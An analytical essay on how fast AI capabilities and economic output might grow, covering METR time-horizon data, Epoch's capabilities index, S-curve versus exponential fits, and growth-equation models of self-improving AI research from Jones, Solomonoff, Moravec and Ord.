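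Shortages of land and energy would probably not stop growth immediately. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. If output could grow a hundredfold before reaching such limits, it could grow by 30% a year for more than 17 years. It is harder to estimate how quickly people or robots could build the power stations and factories. The fastest growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is about 15% in one year, in China, which was copying technology from elsewhere.

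Slow automation could reduce annual growth by spreading the same total gain over a longer period. A 10,000-fold rise in output would mean growth of 36% a year if it took 30 years, but only 12% a year if it took 80. Erdil and Besiroglu think that full automation would take at most 40 years, and that the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains because they had been holding back all the others. They consider physical work, such as general-purpose robotics, the most plausible source of a long delay.

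The nine estimates don't add up to a strong case for explosive growth. If each objection with a range of 10–33% had a 20% chance of being decisive, each of the others had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put it higher, at 33–66% if AI able to do most human work arrives this century, because the objections are related. AI that is very good at solving problems may get past several obstacles at once. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the final figure depend heavily on how capable one expects AI to be.

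Davidson is slightly more cautious and estimates a chance of more than one in three that AI able to replace human workers would cause explosive growth. Other economists seem much more doubtful. In the survey he cites, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey had no question about advanced AI, and the experts saw growth rates only from 1900 onwards, after the period when growth accelerated.

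## Whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially

The steady-trend argument assumes that AI has improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, as chips and solar modules did. Most of the evidence comes from two long records. METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score.

### How METR derives a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates it from 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

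1. Professionals attempt each task, usually about four of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure instead.
2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times without help, and a program scores the results. How long the AI takes doesn't matter.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises.
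4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

The curve is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *a* is the model's ability, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b* minutes. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.4, the 50% horizon is 181 minutes and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

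A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do anything a person can do in three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human task times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Results also vary a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

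### The series and its doubling time

The first five horizons in this table come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

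METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and revised its estimates (METR, 2026). On the new tasks, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, 20% is about five weeks of progress, so the correction hardly changes the long-term trend.

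The usual figure for the doubling time is now four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives. The choice of figure matters because doubling every four months means 8-fold growth per year, while doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth.

We can't tell from the data which is closer, partly because the newest horizon estimates are uncertain. Lee notes that METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from o1 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 4.8 months if the true horizon is 5 hours, 3.4 months if it is 12 hours, and 2.1 months if it is 66 hours.

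To measure a model's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart therefore stopped being informative when people most wanted to know whether growth was accelerating.

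Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

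Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with the older part of the series. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of this easier progress between GPT-4 and o1, so their improvement in those years was less impressive than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. METR's curves don't use release dates, so the method does not build in a trend over time.

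### A straight line on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a much wider range of tests. Todd says there are 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and notes that Epoch dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024. In Epoch's data, the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026.

This is a straight line on an ordinary scale, which shows only that progress has been steady in the units Epoch constructed. It doesn't contradict the exponential growth in METR's chart, because the scale, like that of Epoch's mathematics index, has no natural zero. If Epoch had given every model 100 points fewer, the annual gain would still be 14 points, but it would be a much larger percentage of the best score.

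Both charts can be right under METR's formula. The logarithm of the horizon is *a*/*b*, so if ability *a* rises by the same amount every year and *b* stays the same, the horizon grows exponentially. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure, because the rule comes from models METR had already tested.

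Modest gains in accuracy could produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete, a point that Ge and colleagues take from earlier research. Suppose a task consists of many equal steps, and a single mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693. If developers halved the error rate every four months, the model's horizon, meaning the task length it has a 50% chance of finishing, would double every four months, even if its accuracy per step were already close to 100%.

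To judge the speed of takeoff, we would like to know how quickly AI becomes able to do research, and neither record measures that directly. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

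A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a given level of ability by five doublings, or 20 months at the usual rate. But Naam finds that the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have given better models harder work. If the gap keeps widening, though, the growth rate on METR's chart will overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful to researchers.

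### An S-curve through the same data

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that had led METR's chart between GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. To their horizons they fitted:

horizon = *L* × *σ*(*c* × date + *d*)

Here *L* is the ceiling, *c* and *d* set the speed and timing, and *σ* is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The best-fitting curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

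The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the S-curve, since Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise exactly this error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. The exponential's squared errors total about 5,100 across the 15 models, and a single miss of 71 minutes on one of the newest models would account for all of it. Predicting double the true horizon for GPT-4 would add only 16 to that total.

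The S-curve also has one more parameter, but with 15 readings, the usual penalty for this is far too small to cancel such a large difference in error, so the mismatch between the two fitting methods matters more. An exponential fitted to the raw horizons would have done better on this test than METR's did, though perhaps still worse than the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they calculated every error on the data they used for fitting.

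Later models provide a better test of the curve. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the supposed inflection point, and its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR was using in 2025. Since the inflection point lies at half the ceiling, the ceiling can't have been much more than four and a half hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. One uncertain measurement wouldn't be enough to reject the curve, but Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16.

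### Growth from several technologies

Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model, in which AI progress comes from two technologies. One is the basic language model. The other is reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In simplified form:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

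Each ability follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. It puts the end of rapid growth about a year later than the paper's single S-curve does, which shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of model.

To show how a plateau could follow growth that looks exponential, they proved a theorem about *k* technologies whose effects multiply:

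*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *s*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*s*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *ks*)

Here *x* is time and *s*, which must be at least 2, is the interval between successive technologies' inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In these units, each S-curve's growth rate equals the share of its ceiling that it has not yet reached. These shares all start close to 1, so the product initially grows at a rate of about *k*. The total rate falls by about 1 each time a technology levels off, and growth stops after the last one does.

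With three technologies, the growth rate is therefore about 3, then 2, then 1, then 0. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress that continues until the last inflection point, but the percentage rate falls throughout. On a logarithmic chart, the curve would bend downwards each time a technology matured, whereas METR's chart bent upwards around 2024. The theorem can't produce such an acceleration because it assumes that every technology has the same speed and is already growing at the start. Ge and colleagues' fitted model is more flexible, since reasoning arrives late and grows at its own rate.

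The theorem does support the more modest claim that the trend ends if nobody finds the next technology in time. Growth in computing has likewise depended on a succession of methods. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that the main question is whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. We can't predict such a breakthrough by fitting a curve to past horizons.

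### How long a trend usually lasts

Replying in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that forecasters keep expecting this to happen just as they are writing. For years, official projections showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but it did not. United Nations projections have similarly shown birth rates stabilising soon in countries where they went on falling. His leading example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the first model released after their analysis was well above their curve.

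These are examples he picked because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often predictions of a plateau are wrong. He also discusses the airspeed record, which did level off. His main advice is to study what drives a trend. For people who think that AI progress is too mysterious for that, he suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. With the distribution he assumes, a trend that has lasted *T* years has this chance of lasting at least *s* more:

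chance = *T* / (*T* + *s*)

Alexander counts from 2019, which makes *T* seven years. The trend therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. Seven years is the median remaining duration, though he calls it the average. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, which Alexander says should be when the trend last changed shape. If growth sped up with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the current trend was a little over two years old in December 2026. The same rule then gives roughly a 50% chance of another change within about two years, and that change could be a further acceleration.

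Alexander is right that this plateau forecast failed, and right to ask anyone who predicts a plateau for a reason to expect one soon. But Ge and colleagues were also right that METR's exponential forecast was fragile. An excellent fit up to November 2025 couldn't show how long the underlying technologies would keep improving, and the failure of the plateau forecast doesn't make the exponential one reliable.

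### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves by testing them on data it had not used to fit them, which avoided the main weakness of the S-curve study. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves and compared their errors over the following six months.

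The candidates ranged from a straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest. The others were two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and four curves that steepened in different ways. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth in task length, and a steepening curve means super-exponential growth.

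None of the eight was an S-curve, and only the two with breaks could show a slowdown. The comparison was designed to detect acceleration, so it provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several steepening curves did almost as well on each measure. The two-line fit also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 could not have fit the second line before any reasoning model had been released.

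WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line giving the best forecasts and no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct results. Developers have focused on these subjects, and progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The models' poor results on judgement in METR's November update fit this explanation.

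### A single change or continuing acceleration

As in the long history of computing, the speed-up could be a single jump to a new exponential rate or part of a lasting super-exponential trend. The next table shows how similar the two can look. In the first case, a horizon doubles every seven months for a year and a half, then every four months. In the second, the growth rate rises smoothly from the start, and the curve is fitted as closely as possible to the first case over three and a half years.

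| Year | One change of rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 134 | 126 |
| 3.5 | 380 | 410 |
| 4.5 | 3,000 | 5,900 |
| 5.5 | 24,000 | 130,000 |

During the first three and a half years, about as long as the record Epoch studied, the two curves differ by at most about 18%, much less than METR's uncertainty about a single recent model. A year later they differ by a factor of two, and two years later by more than five. By then, the curve with the steadily rising growth rate doubles every two and a half months. Six-month forecasts can't reliably separate such curves because the curves stay close together over six months.

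It is hard to tell what caused the change because several things changed at once. Epoch notes that within a few months developers began using much more reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power for each answer, and training them to reason before answering.

Some of these gains may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. A developer that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning without any new chips, but after that, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the developer's total computing power.

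Todd also describes an argument for lasting acceleration. A model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting weeks may need few new skills for tasks lasting months. Each doubling of the horizon would then be easier than the last. A commenter on his article replies that people don't seem to work this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a task of several weeks alone can't necessarily run a project that takes years.

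Todd asked the same question about Mythos Preview, which seemed to make about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't repeat, though he did not rule out general skills or faster research. Before METR had tested the model, he estimated that its 80% horizon would be about 6 hours if the jump was real. Naam's version of METR's chart shows about 4 hours, which is still about four times the figure he gives for Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier.

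## When self-improvement produces explosive growth

We can't yet tell from curve fitting whether AI progress sped up once or is still accelerating. Another approach is to assume a feedback loop and work out what kind of growth it would produce. Economists and computer scientists have done this for decades, mostly with variants of one equation.

### The growth equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

*A* is the level of the technology and *k* is a constant. The growth exponent, *p*, determines how much a higher level speeds up further improvement. If *p* is 0, *A* gains the same amount every year. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If *p* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate doubles.

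Suppose *A* starts at 1 with a growth rate of *g*. The solution is:

*p* = 1: *A* = e^(*gt*)

*p* ≠ 1: *A* = (1 − (*p* − 1) × *g* × *t*)^(−1/(*p* − 1))

When *p* is below 1, the outer bracket grows over time and *A* follows a power law. When *p* is above 1, the bracket shrinks, and *A* reaches infinity when the bracket reaches zero:

time to infinity = 1 / (*g* × (*p* − 1))

A quantity that doubles every year has a *g* of 0.69. Starting from that rate, *A* reaches infinity after 7.2 years if *p* is 1.2, and after 1.4 years if *p* is 2.

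| Year | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8 | 15 | none |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32 | 368 | none |
| 7 | 5.9 | 12 | 128 | 44 million | none |
| 10 | 7.9 | 20 | 1,024 | none | none |

Any exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity, which here means a point where the curve reaches infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of only 2 was enough. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he points out that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but never disappears.

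Growth can look exponential for a decade even if *p* is only close to 1, although economists often call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires *p* to be exactly 1. If *p* is 1.01, the singularity is 144 years away. After ten years *A* is 1,317, compared with 1,024 under exact exponential growth and 814 if *p* is 0.99. Nobody could tell these three curves apart with data as noisy as METR's.

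The date of the singularity is therefore extremely uncertain if *p* might be close to 1. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that in their model, even when a forecaster is certain that *p* is above 1, the average waiting time is infinite if *p* could be arbitrarily close to 1. A median date would still make sense.

### When outside effort drives research

The growth equation doesn't explain where *p* comes from. For that, most recent work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

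d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*ᵃ × *A*^(1 − *b*)

*A* is again the level of the technology, *L* is the amount of research effort, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *a* allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If *a* is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent *b* measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by *A* makes this clearer:

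growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

If *b* is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once the technology is twice as good.

Now suppose research effort comes from outside and grows by a steady percentage each year. More effort pushes the growth rate up, and rising difficulty pushes it down. The two balance when:

*a* × growth rate of *L* = *b* × growth rate of *A*

If the technology is growing faster than this, difficulty rises faster than effort can make up for it, and growth slows. If the technology is growing more slowly, the extra effort wins and growth speeds up. Either way, *A* settles into exponential growth:

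growth rate of *A* = *r* × growth rate of *L*, where *r* = *a* / *b*

The ratio *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows by 7% a year, the technology grows by 3.5% a year when *r* is 0.5 and by 35% a year when *r* is 5. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so we should expect growing outside effort to produce steady exponential growth whether the returns are poor or excellent.

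### When the technology supplies the effort

The returns become decisive once the technology does its own research. Suppose *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *C* is a fixed amount of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so:

*L* = *C* × *A*

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*ᵃ × *A*^(1 + *a* − *b*)

This is the growth equation with *p* = 1 + *a* − *b*. Growth is explosive if *a* is larger than *b*, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

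*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with a simple example. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two AIs, which write two papers a month. The pace of later doublings depends on how many papers each one requires.

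| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.71 |

Research gets harder in every row. In the first row, difficulty triples while the number of AIs only doubles, so progress slows down. In the last row, difficulty rises by half while the number of AIs doubles, so progress speeds up. The doubling times there add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. The feedback argument therefore holds even if ideas get harder to find, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

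### What a past exponential implies

If people supplied a technology's research effort and that effort grew steadily, we can estimate *r* from the historical record:

*r* = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research effort

For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues report that transistor counts grew about 35% a year and research effort about 7% a year, so *r* is about 5. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Tom Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that these may be somewhat too high.

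For the whole economy, *r* is much lower. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, that doubling research spending eventually improves technology by about 25%, implies an *r* of only 0.32. Yet output per person in the richest countries has grown exponentially for more than a century, and on a logarithmic chart it follows a fairly straight line, as chips do. If each began to supply its own research effort in proportion to its level, progress in chips would explode, while progress in the wider economy would slow down.

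This undermines the steady-trend argument's inference from past growth to future growth. The constant growth rate of transistor counts depended on effort that also grew at a constant rate, so it isn't evidence that transistor counts would keep growing at the same rate if effort started to grow faster. The constant rate doesn't support the feedback argument either, because a technology with poor returns would also have grown at a constant rate.

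The figure of 5 for chips depends on two conditions. The first is that the extra research caused the progress. If half the doublings would have happened anyway because of discoveries in other fields, *r* falls to about 2.6. If all of them would have happened anyway, we can't learn anything about returns to chip research from the calculation.

The second condition concerns the unit used to measure progress, because *r* depends on it. Squaring every transistor count would double its growth rate and raise *r* from 5 to 10, even though the chips were the same. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much research effort each doubling supplies. Each doubling of the transistor count made the next about 14% harder, so progress would accelerate if each doubling also added more than 14% to research effort. That would be easy to achieve if chips can do the research, but for most of their history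 they have contributed little to it by themselves.

### Better researchers or more of them

Treating AI research as a quantity of effort also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under Jones's equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

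Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary. AI can do some share of them, and people must do the rest. Progress can increase this share, which Tadepalli calls capability, or it can increase the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, which is efficiency. With the number of people and the amount of computing power fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

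If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become a bottleneck. The most that research can speed up, even with unlimited AI labour, is:

(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, research can go at most about 6 times as fast if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times as fast if it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and total research effort can't exceed what the people and existing AI workers could supply together.

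Each condition has its own version of *r*, and the lower one determines whether growth explodes. So a high *r* for efficiency isn't enough if some tasks keep requiring humans. But AI doesn't have to be able to do every task, as long as the share that requires humans shrinks quickly enough.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

Computer scientists studied these loops before economists did. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined that people had built machines as capable as human computer scientists. He estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every four years at the time. He assumed that the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar was proportional to the total number of human and artificial computer scientists, and that people spent a fixed amount each year on adding artificial ones.

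In Solomonoff's model, as computing got cheaper, the same money bought more researchers, who made its price fall faster. He calculated that if one year's spending at the initial price bought as much research capacity as the entire human field, capacity would become infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

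Solomonoff didn't expect anything infinite to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and that the weakest part of his model was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past declines in cost had depended on a series of radically new technologies. He foresaw several more, enough to continue the trend for several orders of magnitude, but thought we had only faith that undiscovered ones would follow.

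*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a period when people and computers do research together. It assumes that people add to knowledge at a constant rate, computers add to it in proportion to their power, and each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. If only people do research, computing power grows exponentially. If computers contribute too, it goes to infinity on a finite date, although for a long time its growth looks almost exactly like the exponential.

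If people alone would double computing power every two years, then in Moravec's model the growth rate nine years before the singularity is only 5% higher than it would be without the computers' help. It is 55% higher three years before and 3.4 times as high one year before. We could therefore learn little from decades of steady growth about whether computers were helping to speed up their own improvement.

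Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he weakened it so that computing power rose with the square of knowledge, there was still a singularity, but when computing power rose only in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. Hanson's mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) quotes a related objection from the programmer Hal Finney, who expected diminishing returns (*b* in Jones's equation) and losses from coordinating so many computers and people (*a*).

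Solomonoff and Moravec both left out rising difficulty. In the speed explosion that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff, successive doublings of computer speed take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling is also 14% harder than the last, as with transistor counts, they take 2, 1.14, 0.65 and 0.37 years, and the singularity comes only about eight months later. There is no singularity if each doubling is at least twice as hard as the last.

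### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the basic growth equation, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is an accident of the formula. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces *A*ᵖ with any positive function *f*(*A*). Since *f*(*A*) is the speed of improvement at each level, the time needed to pass through all levels is:

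time to infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the total is infinite. Growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. Ord suggests this could happen if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn from one another. He also notes that Kurzweil preferred this form because Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

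Growth of this kind isn't necessarily slower than hyperbolic growth. One of Moravec's equations, scaled to start at the same rate as the table above, gives:

*A* = e^(2ᵗ − 1)

The percentage growth rate doubles every year. After three years *A* is about 1,100, compared with 15 for the hyperbolic curve with *p* = 1.2. After five years it is about 29 trillion, compared with 368. The hyperbolic curve overtakes this one only shortly before reaching infinity, when both values are too large to be meaningful. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how it behaves as *A* grows without limit, which may have little to do with how fast it grows through the range that matters.

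### Why generation time matters

Ord objects to these equations mainly because they treat feedback as instantaneous. People or AIs have to design, train and test a better AI before it can contribute to the next one. Each cycle therefore takes some time, called the generation time, and progress comes in steps.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a singularity is impossible. Only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. For a singularity, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

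1. The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite.
2. The improvements from all the generations add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a year satisfy the first condition, because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit, although very slowly. The second condition is much easier to meet, since even adding the same fixed amount each time is enough. Larger and larger improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

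Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. In their model, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents a singularity. Growth can still be doubly exponential, with the total number of doublings eventually growing by a factor of *r* during each delay.

This difference can be hard to see from doubling times alone. Suppose each generation takes a year and successive generations multiply *A* by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The doubling time falls from a year to six months, four months and three months, and would approach zero if the pattern continued. But the generation time stays at a year, so there is no singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

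Suppose each generation in Solomonoff's example doubles speed but must take at least three months.

| Year | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | none | 512 |
| 6 | none | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical until year 3.75. After that, the minimum prevents a singularity by keeping growth exponential, though at 16-fold a year instead of the original 1.4-fold. With the minimum, a total improvement of at least 10,000-fold takes 6¼ years, compared with almost exactly four years without it and 28 years at the original pace.

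Ord lists self-improvement loops with generations of very different lengths. Some take decades, such as replacing the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips, and some take months, such as improving the main training run of a language model. Others take seconds, such as rewriting the software tools around a fixed model, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly. Forethought notes that developers could use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Training runs could keep getting shorter for a while, but Ord seems right that this can't continue forever.

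He thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through several stages. Progress would start as an exponential driven by people, speed up as AI took over the work and shortened the generations, and settle into a faster exponential once the generation time reached its minimum. It would eventually flatten as the technology approached a ceiling. Similarly, in Hanson's history of economic growth, a fast exponential replaces a slow one after a period of acceleration.

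### Recognising an explosion in progress

Improvements in research also arrive at irregular times, which makes an explosion harder to detect and predict. In the model Li and colleagues studied, each improvement multiplies *A* by some factor, and improvements come more often as *A* rises. Randomness doesn't change whether growth explodes, but it widens the range of dates when the explosion could happen.

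In one example, *p* is 1.39 and *A* initially doubles every 4.5 months. If progress were smooth, *A* would reach infinity after 16.65 months. If progress instead comes in random improvements of 10% each, the standard deviation of the time remaining is about 14% of its expected value. This percentage doesn't shrink as the singularity gets closer, so a forecast made with two months left would be proportionally as uncertain as one made with 16 months left.

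By their formula, an observer would need to see about 29 such improvements to tell this process from one in which improvements arrive at a constant average rate, with a 5% chance of error. By then *A* would be about 16 times its initial level, and in the smooth version two thirds of the time until *A* reaches infinity would have passed. Real observers would need longer, because the calculation assumes they see every improvement as it happens and already know the initial rate. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development.

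The choice of measure can also produce a false alarm. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI's failure rate falls steadily to zero, this average goes to infinity on a particular date, even though the AI has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience. Super-exponential growth in METR's time horizon would therefore not by itself show that AI was speeding up its own development.

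### What the equations leave out

Every technology has some ceiling, but a constant *p* above 1 implies unlimited growth. The ceiling could come from the laws of physics, the best possible design for silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of suitable training data. Ord points out that an explosion could stall far below the highest possible intelligence. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting level, the explosion would end after about ten doublings.

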